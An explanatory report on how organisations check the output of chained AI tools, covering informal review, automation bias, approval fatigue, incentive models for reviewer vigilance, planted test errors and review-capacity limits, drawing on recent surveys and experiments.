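# Checking the output of connected AI tools: why informal human review fails to scale and what organisations build instead

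## What checking AI output involves and how firms begin doing it

Generative AI tools produce text, figures, code and images in response to instructions, and businesses now use them for a wide range of office work. Many of these tools run on large language models (LLMs), which generate language from patterns in very large bodies of text. The tools' output is usually fluent but sometimes wrong, so somebody has to decide whether it can go to a customer or on to the next stage of a job. Manual validation means a person examining an AI output to decide whether it is fit to use.

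Most firms start by checking AI output informally. Whoever asked for the output looks it over and uses it if it seems all right. This manual validation has no written standard, assigned reviewer, set depth or record. The alternative is a designed validation system, which specifies in advance what to check, where, how thoroughly, who or what does the checking, and what happens when an output fails.

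The choice between them becomes pressing as firms add and connect tools. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people, found that 56% worked for organisations using AI in three or more business functions, up from 51% a year earlier. At companies with more than $1 billion in revenue, the share scaling up AI agents (systems that plan and carry out several steps on their own) rose from 27% to 40%. At smaller companies it stayed at 22%.

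AI tools form a chain when one uses another's output as its input. Each point where output passes from one tool to the next is a handoff. An escaped error is one that passes every check and reaches someone who relies on the output.

A research firm might connect four AI tools, with three handoffs between them. One extracts figures from company filings, a second calculates changes, a third drafts a client report and a fourth sends it. At first, the analyst who requested the report reads it before it goes out.

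Suppose a filing gives revenue of $412 million for the latest year, $380 million for the year before and $371 million for the year before that. Growth over the latest year is (412 − 380) / 380, or 8.4%. If the extraction tool takes the prior-year figure from the wrong column, the calculation tool will correctly compute (412 − 371) / 371, and the client will read that revenue rose 11.1%, with nothing in the sentence to suggest an error.

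### Four acts that people call review

When the analyst says "I reviewed it", this could mean any of four things, and they catch different errors.

The quickest check is reading for plausibility, which means asking whether the draft makes sense. The 11.1% passes this check unless the reader happens to remember something about the company. Reading for plausibility seems to be common. In *Vibe Analysis*, Spivak, Krishna and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people who use LLMs in making data visualisations. Eight described looking for visible errors, which one of them called the "sniff test". Another described code that ran but grouped the data incorrectly, with results that "usually look very fine at first glance".

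Comparing with a source takes longer. The analyst opens the filing, finds the revenue line and sees that the tool read the wrong column. Only three of the 18 practitioners mentioned checking against the raw data, although five made spot checks, such as verifying a few data points. People could name several techniques, and the sample is too small to estimate how common each one is. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger survey of the US public from May 2025, with 890 usable answers to an open question about checking. Some 75% said they checked at least sometimes, but only 25% mentioned cross-referencing with other sources. Another 11% said they checked when a result looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew. Kelley and colleagues point out that people who rely on suspicion to decide when to check may miss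 the errors that are hard to spot.

Comparing an answer with its source also requires that the source exist. Abdulhamid, Nyairo and colleagues (2026), in *Making Generative AI Workable at Work*, interviewed 27 workers at 21 small and medium-sized businesses in Kenya and Nigeria. One, a sales and marketing lead, kept clicking links an AI tool had cited and finding dead pages. The answer seemed right, but the worker had nothing to defend it with if a client asked. These interviews date from 2023, and fabricated references may well be rarer now, but finding support for a claim that arrives without any is extra work regardless of the model's error rate.

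Testing by use means running the code or tool being checked. Four of the visualisation practitioners ran the code an LLM had written for them. In the research firm, the analyst might test the calculation tool on a company whose growth rate is already on file. The tool would return the right number, but today's report would still be wrong because the tool received faulty input. This kind of test provides evidence about the tool, but little about any particular input.

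A person asked to approve an action, such as sending the report, may allow or refuse it without examining the content at all. The best usage data on approval are in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers the company's coding agent, Claude Code. By default, Claude Code requires the user to approve each action. Newer users switched to automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving actions in advance to stepping in when something goes wrong.

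That style suits work that a person can undo. Across the customers' agents, 73% of tool calls appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is emailing a customer, which is the only thing the research firm's fourth tool does. The 73% figure also needs care because an AI model made the classifications, software engineering accounts for nearly half of the calls, and a person "in the loop" may have compared the output with a source or merely clicked a button.

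A rule requiring review does not settle which of these acts takes place. One respondent to Kelley and colleagues worked under a company policy requiring a check of every AI response, but said that only the responses that seemed suspect got a second look with another tool. The advice firms receive is often just as unspecific. Salesforce's training page *Use Human-in-the-Loop Practices in Your Business* suggests asking a colleague to look at AI content before using it, adding a human sign-off where it touches customers, and writing into policy that product documentation must undergo human review for accuracy, brand voice, ethics and legal compliance. This is sensible, but the model wording names no reviewer and no source to check against. In the page's own cautionary example, a marketing team reads dozens of AI-written taglines and picks the cleverest without comparing it with existing slogans.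 The team learns only once the campaign is live that a competitor has used a nearly identical slogan for years.

### What the person who asked for the output knows

Informal checking works better than its lack of structure would suggest, in large part because the analyst doing it also chose the company and typed the request. They may recall that growth was about 8%, or that the company restated its accounts in the spring, and they know which number the client will act on. So they might question a growth figure of 11.1% when nobody else would. None of this knowledge is in the draft. A colleague who takes over the checking six months later gets a well-written page without that knowledge and, quite possibly, without the filing to check it against.

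The workers Abdulhamid and colleagues interviewed were aware of this. A trainer in the power sector warned that outside your own field "you cannot review it, you cannot check", and advised people to use AI within their expertise. Not knowing a subject makes checking more necessary but also harder. One participant in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a qualitative study of LLM users, reported being more likely to verify an answer when they knew less about the subject. Yet when participants in that study did not verify answers, it mostly appeared to be because they lacked expertise.

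### How firms begin

AI adoption in the Kenyan and Nigerian businesses came mostly from workers trying tools out, without a formal programme. Abdulhamid and colleagues use the term "release work" for what their interviewees then did to make a draft defensible before it reached a client. Usually one person did this alone. One small law practice, using tools from 2023, had gone further and assigned a librarian to check legislation against the official gazette and the government printers. It also instructed staff to treat AI output as a starting point and go back to the statutes.

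Teams that build products on LLMs often begin by trying the system out and judging by feel. In *Results-Actionability Gap*, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 practitioners in early 2025, and 12 had started with these "vibe checks". Only three could explain with any clarity what they did during one. Eleven had tried to turn their habits into something reusable, but most said they had not got as far as they wanted. Individual users also vary in how often they check. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, 38% said they always verified output, 51% said they did so selectively and 11% said they never did.

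*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what happens once agents are in regular use. Between April and November 2025, the researchers interviewed engineering teams for 20 case studies and ran an online survey that drew 306 valid responses. They based their main results on the 86 responses about systems in production or pilot use. Every survey question was optional, so the number of respondents varies a good deal from question to question.

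| Finding in Pan and colleagues | Share | Who answered |
|---|---|---|
| People evaluate the agent's output | 74% | 31 survey respondents |
| AI reviewers (models that judge another model's output) evaluate it | 52% | 31 survey respondents |
| Fixed rules evaluate it | 42% | 31 survey respondents |
| The agent runs about ten steps at most before a person intervenes | 68% | 60 survey respondents |
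| The team has no benchmark set (prepared tasks with expected answers) | 75% | 20 case-study teams |

The 74% figure represents 23 of 31 respondents, and sampling error alone gives it a margin of roughly 15 percentage points either way. The difference between AI reviewers and fixed rules is three respondents. Respondents could choose several methods, and all the case-study teams that used AI reviewers also kept people checking alongside them. "Human evaluation" covers both experts helping to test a system during development and staff approving its suggestions in daily use, so it does not necessarily mean that a person read every output.

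The sample also has problems. The case-study teams were mostly in the Americas, and the survey went out through events linked to the University of California, Berkeley, and through professional networks. Pan and colleagues present the results as qualitative evidence of how practitioners work and advise against treating them as fixed estimates of prevalence. The models in use were those of 2025, so the step counts in particular may have risen since.

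A slightly later and much larger survey, LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering*, had similar results. It drew 1,340 responses between 18 November and 2 December 2025. The reported rates were 59.8% for human review, 53.3% for AI reviewers and 52.4% for testing on prepared sets before release. Among respondents with agents already in production, 22.8% did no evaluation at all. LangChain sells software for building and evaluating agents, and 63% of its respondents worked in technology, so this sample doesn't represent business as a whole either. But human review was the most common method in both surveys, followed by AI reviewers, and the gap between 74% and 60% is about what one would expect given that the earlier survey had only 31 respondents.

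### When informal checking is enough

Informal review can be reasonable when volume is low, the checker is an expert and mistakes are easy to reverse. If the research firm sends five reports a week and each takes twenty minutes to read, an analyst who knows the companies can check them all in under two hours. If the reports go to a colleague, a wrong growth rate requires only an apology and a corrected file. In that case, a written standard and a log of every check would probably take more work than fixing the errors they prevented. Some firms deliberately create these conditions. Teams told Pan and colleagues that they deployed agents internally first, because errors there do less damage and experts are close at hand.

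Informal checking also shows a firm what can go wrong, which it needs to know before it can write a useful standard. Van der Maden and colleagues argue that vibe checks are a necessary adaptation to unpredictable systems and deserve support. One of their interviewees used early, unstructured trials to decide what to look for in later, structured ones, and another turned gut reactions into a written list of quality markers. Other interviewees had regrets. One thought the evaluation tooling should be in place before anyone builds the product, and another said that unsystematic evaluations had never fed into the design. These accounts may conflict less than they seem to, since the informal stage helped the people who wrote down what they found.

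The habit stops being reasonable with growth, most obviously because there are more outputs to check. At fifty reports a week, the same reading takes more than sixteen hours, so the analyst will skim, skip some or fall behind.

Adding handoffs between tools causes problems even at low volume. When the analyst copied figures from one tool to the next by hand, they saw the extracted numbers before anything used them. Once the firm connects the tools, the analyst sees only the finished report, where numbers from the wrong column have already led to a confident sentence about growth. Close supervision of each step also gets harder as the work gets longer. In Anthropic's data, 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. Automating the last handoff can also make mistakes more serious, because if the fourth tool sends its output without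 the analyst's review, an error that the analyst would previously have corrected goes to the client.

The checker also gets further from the source as the service grows. The firm hands the reading to someone who did not request the report, and later perhaps to someone who does not follow the company at all. This person may be as careful as the analyst was, but they have never seen the filing and do not have the 8% in mind to compare with the 11.1%. Unless the extraction tool passed along the page and column it read from, they will have to search the filing for the number themselves.

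## Why people check the same kind of output inconsistently

Suppose the research firm asks two colleagues to review the draft report without giving them a written standard. The first reads it closely, fixes an awkward sentence and recalculates the growth rate from the two revenue figures in the draft. The calculation, (412 − 371) / 371, gives 11.1%, as the draft states, so the first reviewer passes the report. The second opens the filing, sees that the $371 million belongs to an earlier year and sends the report back. Both worked carefully and would say they had checked the numbers.

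These verdicts are inconsistent because the same report passed with one reviewer and failed with the other. Consistent verdicts can still be inaccurate. If both colleagues had recalculated from the draft, they would have agreed, and the client would still have read the wrong figure of 11.1%. A verdict can also lack independence if the output under review has shaped it. A colleague who opens the filing to look for 371 will find it in the revenue row and may tick it off without checking the year above it.

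Inconsistency, inaccuracy and lack of independence each take different evidence to detect. A firm can detect inconsistency by giving two people the same outputs. It needs outputs with known correct answers to measure inaccuracy. It can detect a lack of independence only by having people judge the same work with and without the AI's answer, or with different answers attached.

A checklist would have helped the two colleagues if it had included comparing every figure and its year with the filing. An item like "check the numbers" would not have helped, because both of them had already done that. Reviewers still disagree somewhat when they have detailed criteria. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) had 12 experts with teaching experience score 12 teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten written criteria, before they saw any AI score. The median expert's scores differed from the group's consensus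 by an average of 0.87 points, and the averages for individual experts ranged from 0.58 to 1.00. Reviewers should agree more closely about revenue, because teaching quality is partly a matter of taste.

### Automation bias

Two people with the same checklist can still differ in how carefully they check, and the answer they are checking affects how careful they are. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) brings together several decades of research on why people supervise automated systems badly. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough independent checking.

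Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested how 1,339 Greek teachers responded to a wrong grade. Each teacher saw one student exercise with five answers, a list of which were correct, and a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. In the harsh version, the student had four answers right and deserved an 8. In the lenient version, the student had one right and deserved a 2. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the grade came from either a colleague or an AI system, then asked what grade the teacher would give.

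In the harsh version, teachers who believed a colleague had set the grade ended up about 1.4 points from the fair grade on average, while those who believed an AI had set it ended up about 1.6 points away, a raw difference of about 14%. Using a regression that adjusts for the teachers' subject, county and personal characteristics, Goulas and colleagues estimate a difference of 0.30 points, or 22%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.50. The label therefore very probably mattered, but the size of its effect is uncertain. In the lenient version, the label made no detectable difference.

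Megalokonomou suggests in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* that people take strictness as a sign of competence. The survey answers support this only loosely, since teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's in both versions, though the gap was smaller when the grade was harsh. Whatever the reason, reviewers who treat a three-point error differently depending on its direction and supposed author will reach inconsistent verdicts even when they are careful. Deference to harsh AI grades also appeared stronger among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology, but some of these subgroup estimates overlap too much to be sure.

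The experiment is discouraging about checklists too. Teachers had a list of correct answers, so most of the work a checklist could require was already done. Accepting the 5 would have left a teacher three points from the fair grade, and in the harsh version the average teacher closed only about half of that gap, even when the grade supposedly came from a colleague. The list clearly wasn't enough, though it may have helped a good deal, since Goulas and colleagues did not include a group without it for comparison.

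Wharton School researchers Shaw and Nave (2026) report much stronger deference in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. They use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. In three experiments, participants solved seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people think of 10 cents for the ball, but it costs 5 cents. Participants could consult a chatbot running on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation.

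Popular accounts of the result combine two numbers from different samples. The 1,372 participants are the total across all the experiments. The 79.8% rate of following wrong answers comes from the first experiment, where 238 people had access to the chatbot, and it covers only the occasions when they opened the chat and the chatbot was wrong. They opened it on about 53% of the puzzles where it would have given a wrong answer, so they followed a wrong answer on roughly 42% of those puzzles.

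Some people who gave the chatbot's wrong answer would have made the same mistake alone, because it was the answer people tend to think of first. Comparing accuracy with and without the chatbot accounts for this. People without it got 45.8% of puzzles right. People with it got 71.0% right when its answers were correct and 31.5% when they were wrong, so wrong answers lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points. Access to the chatbot also raised people's confidence in their answers by 11.7 points, even though about half of its answers were wrong. People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, and people who scored higher on a short reasoning test were less likely to.

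Neither experiment closely resembles business review. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) includes the complaint that controlled studies of oversight mostly use artificial verification tasks, and the puzzles are an example. Participants answered questions with an adviser available, and a wrong answer harmed nobody. Someone reviewing a client report knows that a client will act on it and may know the company, but may also have to go and find a filing, while the puzzle-solvers had everything they needed on the screen. The grading experiment is closer, since the teachers were professionals judging a proposed verdict in their own field, but each of them judged a single invented case. The experiments are good evidence that people defer to AI, but a firm should not use 79.8% or 22% to predict how many errors its own reviewers will miss.

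### Anchoring and fluent text

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer a person sees, whoever supplied it. It probably explains part of the 1.4-point gap among teachers who thought they were correcting a colleague. But no teacher graded the exercise without a proposed grade, so some of the gap may come from ordinary disagreement about what the work deserved.

One precaution is to have reviewers reach their own judgement first, as Dong and colleagues did in their study. After scoring the videos blind, the experts saw an AI's scores and reasons, and could revise their own scores. The researchers had changed some of the AI scores by at least two points. They warned the experts that the assistant could be wrong, but did not mention the planted errors. The experts also rated how far they agreed with each AI score. Given one correct score and one planted error, someone using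 these ratings could pick out the error about 77% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

That is well above chance, but it leaves a lot of room for mistakes, given that the errors were large and the experts had already watched the video and written down their own score. On scores the researchers had not altered, seeing the AI's view reduced the experts' average error from 0.87 to 0.73 points. This may overstate the improvement, because the person who set the reference scores had also read the AI's comments. All the experts scored blind first, so the study can't show how much worse they would have done if they hadn't.

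Judging first also takes time, and Mitchell and colleagues note early evidence that people dislike systems designed to reduce their reliance on AI. For the client report, it might be enough for the reviewer to work out the two or three most important figures from the filing before opening the draft. They would then have 8.4% written down when they reached the sentence about 11.1%.

That sentence is also hard to catch because it reads well. People take fluent writing as a sign of accuracy, and Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which users took the mere presence of citations as a sign of accuracy too. The "sniff test" that some data analysts described to Spivak and colleagues depends on errors looking odd, but a wrong figure in a well-written sentence doesn't look odd.

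*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes an experiment in which thirty-six people completed programming tasks with an AI agent whose output was correct, visibly broken or defective in a way that did not show. Participants who missed the hidden defects were often highly confident. Some ran generic checks. Others never produced evidence that could have exposed the problem, or had it and misread it. The experiment did not vary how polished the output looked, so it cannot separate the effect of polish from the absence of a warning sign.

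More effort would not have helped people who were running the wrong check. A check is informative only if it would give a different result for a wrong output than for a right one. Recalculating the 11.1% growth rate from the figures in the draft would not reveal the error, because the draft also contains the wrong revenue figure on which the rate is based. Each item on a checklist for AI output should probably name the evidence to look at and the error it could reveal.

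### Rare errors, repeated approvals and disused skills

If one report in a hundred contains a serious error and a reviewer reads ten a day, they will meet an error about once every two working weeks. Vigilance, meaning sustained attention to rare events, is hard to keep up at that rate.

The experiments described so far did not test whether people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, though it is natural to expect that they would. Errors were common in all of the experiments. Every grade the teachers saw was wrong, as were about half of the chatbot's answers and 34 of the 120 AI scores in the video study (before the researchers discarded some flawed items). People still missed many of these errors.

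In an older field experiment, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters review nearly 8,000 résumés and randomly varied the quality of the AI recommendations they received. Each recruiter judged the mathematical ability of 44 applicants, according to *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024). Recruiters with the better AI were less accurate than those with the worse one. According to the paper's summary, those with the worse AI spent more time on each résumé and were less likely to select the AI's candidate automatically. More experienced recruiters drove the effect. The experiment shows that people can respond to a better tool by putting in less effort, and that this can reduce accuracy by more than the better tool improves it. It compared particular levels of quality in an older type of tool, so an improvement in AI does not necessarily make the combined result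 worse.

Approval fatigue has a different cause. When an agent asks permission for one action after another, and nearly all of them are harmless, the user stops reading the requests. Mitchell and colleagues draw partly on developers' own descriptions of this tedium. Experienced Claude Code users were more likely to approve actions automatically, which is consistent with fatigue, but they also interrupted the agent more often, so not all of them had stopped paying attention.

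Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. This would be a useful warning sign, although a reviewer who has improved would produce the same pattern. They also recommend grouping related actions so that a person can judge them together, enforcing breaks, and rotating people between tasks or between AI-assisted and unassisted work. They base these proposals on earlier research on automation and do not test them. Rotation is awkward for the research firm because it takes reports away from the analyst who knows the company.

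Over time, reviewers can lose the skill that checking requires. Someone who no longer takes figures from filings may become slower to notice that one came from the wrong column. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation. As a system takes over more of the work, its operators get less of the practice they need to step in when it fails. Shaw and Nave cite research on AI-assisted endoscopy in which doctors became worse at unaided diagnosis after repeatedly deferring to AI. Single-session experiments can't detect this kind of decline.

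*The Institutional Window* (2026) contains a simple model of how much practice people need. Let q be the share of AI outputs with an error. People gain skill at rate φ when they work on a case that the AI gets wrong, and lose it at rate γ on cases they leave to the AI. The smallest share of cases that they must work on themselves to keep their skill steady is then

h = γ / (φq + γ).

As the AI's error rate (q) falls, the share of cases that people must work on (h) rises. For example, if φ is ten times γ, people must work on half of all cases when the AI is wrong 10% of the time, and on 91% when it is wrong 1% of the time. A firm that followed this advice would lose most of the benefit of having the AI.

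The result depends heavily on the assumption that people learn only from the AI's failures. *The Institutional Window* also considers the case where checking a correct output builds some skill, and finds that h still rises as the AI improves, unless people learn exactly as much from correct outputs as from failures. But the rise can be very small. If people learn half as much from a correct output as from a failure, the same example gives 15% and 17%. Working through a filing is presumably good practice whether or not the AI got it right, so the less alarming numbers seem more plausible for this kind of work. Either way, the model supports having reviewers regularly do some of the underlying task without AI, which Mitchell and colleagues also recommend.

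### Why vigilance may cost more as AI improves

The Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon argue that a firm would have trouble keeping even unbiased reviewers attentive, according to a summary published by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative. They start from the premise that vigilance takes effort. When errors are rare, reviewers nearly always find nothing, so those whose reward depends on results seldom gain from that effort. The firm must therefore pay more for the same effort as the AI improves. At some point it may prefer to accept occasional failures, delay adopting the tool or choose a less reliable one that keeps people alert.

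Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, state the problem mathematically. Let q be the error rate before review and c the catch rate, the share of errors that the reviewer finds and corrects. The share of final outputs that are correct is then 1 − q(1 − c). Suppose that careful reading costs the reviewer the equivalent of $1 in effort per report and raises c from 0 to 0.8, and that the firm pays a bonus for every correct report. Careful reading raises the chance of earning the bonus by 0.8q, so it is worthwhile for the reviewer only if the bonus is at least 1 / (0.8q) dollars. At an error rate of 10%, this is $12.50 a report. At 1% it is $125, and the firm has to pay it on almost every report because almost all are correct.

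Yin and colleagues prove that if reviewers are neutral about risk and their pay is linear in accuracy, the cost grows at least in proportion to 1/q, where q is the error rate. More elaborate schemes might reduce the cost considerably, but it still rises as errors become rarer, so long as pay depends only on observed accuracy and never falls when accuracy rises. For these schemes, the proven minimum grows with the logarithm of 1/q, which only doubles as the error rate falls from 10% to 1%.

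There is reasonable evidence for the first premise, that people tend to avoid effort but make more of it when they are rewarded. In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave gave some participants 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and told them immediately whether they had been right. These participants rejected 42.3% of the wrong chatbot answers they saw, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also accepted correct answers slightly more often, so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They still followed the chatbot most of the time when they consulted it and it was wrong. Because they received both payment and feedback, either could have caused the improvement.

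But effort explains only part of the inconsistency. The teachers could find the fair grade with almost no work, and many still did not give it. Some participants in *Looks Fine to Me* saw evidence of a defect but misunderstood it. Paying these people more to be vigilant might not have helped much.

The second premise, that rare errors leave effort unrewarded, depends on what the reviewer's rewards are. Many reviewers earn a salary, take pride in their work and would hate to let a mistake through. According to the Wharton summary, professional norms alone cannot sustain attention when AI rarely fails. That seems plausible, and the recruiter experiment gives it some support, but it is an empirical claim that a model of incentives cannot establish. The economist Susan Athey, whose related model features in Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn’t Necessarily the Best AI*, suggests that people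 may also pay more attention to decisions they have authority over, so a firm might want to leave them in charge even where the AI would decide better.

The cost rises rapidly partly because Yin and colleagues assume that payments cannot be negative, which rules out fines. In the example with a 1% error rate, a fine of $125 for each escaped error would also make careful reading worth $1 to the reviewer. A careful reviewer would miss errors in 0.2% of reports and so lose an average of 25 cents per report, which the firm could add to their pay at little expense. The threat of dismissal can work in a similar way. Firms have good reasons to avoid such penalties, which are severe, fall on careful people who are unlucky, and work only if the firm discovers the errors.

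The conclusion about cost follows from the two premises and the assumptions about payment. But better AI need not lead to more escaped errors. If 10% of reports contain errors and a reviewer catches 80% of those, 2% of reports go out wrong. That falls to 1% if only 1% contain errors and nobody reviews them. Whether a firm should still pay for the check depends on how much harm an escaped error causes.

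Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, reach a more optimistic conclusion using a model where workers divide limited effort between projects. Better AI improves the joint result if workers judge its ability correctly, because they can safely spend less effort on each project and complete more of them. But if they overestimate its ability, they put in too little effort, and over some range a better AI makes the joint result worse. Like Bastani and Cachon's argument, this one is theoretical and does not include an experiment. It suggests that firms should tell reviewers how often a tool fails and on which tasks. Bastani and Cachon also favour tools that are predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, because people then know where to look for errors.

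### Planting errors to keep reviewers alert

Yin and colleagues propose making the reviewer's reward independent of the AI's natural error rate. The firm plants errors in a small share of outputs and pays the reviewer a bonus for each one corrected. If it plants an error in 5% of reports and pays $25 for each one found, careful reading earns the reviewer an average of 0.05 × 0.8 × $25, or $1 a report. This compensates for the effort in the earlier example, however good the AI becomes.

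The evidence that this works as an incentive is a proof and some simulations. The simulations used real survey and protein data, but the reviewers were simulated, with a formula determining how much effort they made. Real people might respond less than the formula predicts, or learn to recognise the planted errors and ignore the rest.

Planted errors are more clearly useful for measurement. Without them, a firm whose reviewers find nothing cannot tell whether the output was good or the reviewers had stopped looking. Dong and colleagues could measure how well experts told bad AI scores from good ones only because they knew where the errors were. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that firms could respond to a missed planted error with a break, a change of task or retraining. They also warn that this is workplace surveillance, that managers may start using the results to judge performance, and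 that a measure tends to stop measuring what it should once it becomes a target.

Good planted errors are hard to make. Dong and colleagues had to discard 8 of their 34 because experts disagreed about the right score or because spotting the error required knowledge from outside the video. Yin and colleagues suggest altering a correct output or reusing a real AI mistake that somebody later corrected. The research firm could reuse the figure from the wrong column. The firm would need to record where it had planted each error and hold those reports back until someone had restored the right number.

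A small firm would also have to wait for useful results. If it planted errors in 5% of its fifty reports a week, it would take about eight weeks to reach 20 errors. If a reviewer caught nine of the 20, the estimated catch rate would be 45%, plus or minus about 22 percentage points. This is enough to show that the reviewer is missing a substantial share of errors, but much too imprecise to rank reviewers. In the meantime, the firm can show reviewers each error soon after they miss it. Megalokonomou argues that people need to see how and when their own judgement is likely to fail, not just be told that AI can be wrong.

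## When output exceeds the time people have to review it

Even a reviewer who never loses concentration can read only so many reports. Suppose the research firm now produces 200 a week. The extraction tool has started giving a page number for every figure, so a proper check takes 12 minutes instead of 20. The firm still needs 40 hours of reviewing a week. If its reviewers have only 20 hours, they can check half of the reports fully or spend six minutes on each.

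Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, writes this limit as an inequality. Let V be the number of outputs in a period and L the reviewer time each one needs at the depth the organisation requires. Review capacity, C, is the reviewer time available in the period at that depth. People can review everything properly only if

V × L ≤ C.

Coverage is C / (V × L), which is 20 / 40, or 50%, for the research firm. When coverage is below 100%, some checking will not happen, even if nobody has decided what to leave out.

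With the 10% error rate and 80% catch rate from the earlier example, 4 of the 20 errors each week escape if the reviewer fully checks every report. If the reviewer fully checks half of the reports and ignores the rest, 12 escape. Spending six minutes on every report is better only if it catches more than 40% of the errors. Some evidence suggests that less time means worse review. Naito cites research on patent examiners whose promotions reduced the hours they had for each application. They searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

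When a reviewer has time to check only half the output, they find 8 errors a week instead of 16, so a manager who counts reported errors may conclude that the tools are getting better.

So far the reviewer reads only the finished reports. Reading the output of all four tools at 12 minutes each would take 160 hours a week. Some outputs would be quicker to check, but not by enough to fit the work into 20 hours. The number of possible connections also rises quickly as a firm adds tools. If any tool can feed any other, n tools allow n(n − 1) directed handoffs, or 12 for four tools and 90 for ten. Real chains use far fewer. The research firm's has three, and ten tools in a line would have nine. The larger number matters more where an agent can call any tool at any point.

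### Backlogs and queues

The review load can exceed capacity for a week or two without much trouble. Suppose the firm's reviewer has 20 hours a week for reviewing and normally needs 15, but needs 40 for two weeks when companies publish their results. The reviewer can then clear the 40-hour backlog in eight weeks using the five spare hours each week, or sooner with some overtime.

If the load is 40 hours every week, the backlog grows by 20 hours a week. After ten weeks it is 200 hours, and a new report will wait ten weeks for review. Naito proves more generally that the backlog has a limit if there is a limit to how far load exceeds capacity over any run of periods, and that it grows indefinitely if average load exceeds capacity in the long run. Overtime can fix a temporary backlog, but a lasting shortage requires fewer outputs, quicker checks or permanently more reviewer time.

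Few firms would let reports wait ten weeks. More likely, the reviewer starts skimming, and the queue disappears because less of each report is being checked. Skimming is harder for a manager to notice than a pile of unread reports.

Queues also lengthen well before reviewers reach full capacity. In the simplest queueing model, one reviewer takes reports in order, and both the arrival of reports and the length of each review vary at random. If reviews take up a share u of the reviewer's time, the average wait before a review starts is u / (1 − u) times the average review time. The wait is 4 times the average review time when the reviewer is busy 80% of the time, and 19 times when they are busy 95% of the time. If reviews average 12 minutes, the average wait rises from 48 minutes to 3.8 working hours, although the reviewer is handling only 19% more reports. This happens because a reviewer who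 has nothing to do on Monday morning can't save that time for the rush on Monday afternoon.

The exact numbers depend on the assumptions. Waits would be half as long if every review took the same time, and shorter still if reports arrived on a schedule. They would be longer if a tool released a hundred reports at once, as automated tools easily can. In any of these cases, prompt review requires some spare capacity, which a manager may be tempted to cut because it looks like idle time.

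### When load grows faster than capacity

Naito's main result concerns growth over several years. Suppose the load, V × L, grows at a compound rate g each year, while hiring and training add a constant amount of capacity each year. However much capacity the organisation starts with, the load eventually overtakes it. If capacity is fixed and starts at s times the load, this takes

t = ln(s) / ln(1 + g) years.

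With 20 hours of weekly capacity, 10 hours of load and 30% annual growth in load, the research firm would run out of capacity in 2.6 years. Doubling capacity to 40 hours would add another 2.6 years, as would each further doubling. If the firm instead added two hours of weekly capacity every year, it would run out after about 3.9 years. Cutting load growth to 15% while keeping capacity at 20 hours would give it 5 years. Capacity can keep up permanently only if it grows by at least the same percentage each year as the load.

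The mathematics is simple and correct, but it may not describe a given organisation. Naito calls the capacity condition an uncalibrated hypothesis, and the 30% is only an illustration. The model also assumes that outsiders can submit as much as they like, as they can to patent offices, courts and academic journals. In December 2025, the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications, about 2.7 times as many as in the previous month, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. Open-source projects have a similar problem. In the survey behind *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 60.7% of respondents who review code said low-effort AI-generated submissions from newcomers were a problem, though only 25.9% called it a major one.

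A firm can restrict what its own tools produce. The research firm could limit itself to 100 reports a week and immediately have enough time to review them all. Naito therefore excludes cases where an institution controls its own caseload, such as a hospital whose fixed medical staff use AI in diagnosis. But firms usually adopt these tools to produce more, so they may not want to limit their output.

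### What happened to review in software

The best evidence on this comes from software development, where the tools log both the work and its review. Developers usually propose a change as a pull request, which colleagues can comment on and approve before somebody merges it into the product. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the company's records from January 2024 to April 2026, covering 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests.

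The company reached its target in the tenth month. Total volume grew faster than output per engineer, and the number of reviewers did not keep up.

| Measure in He and colleagues | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Volume of pull requests (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 3.1 |
| Number of people reviewing (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 1.5 |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
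| Pull requests that an AI tool reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

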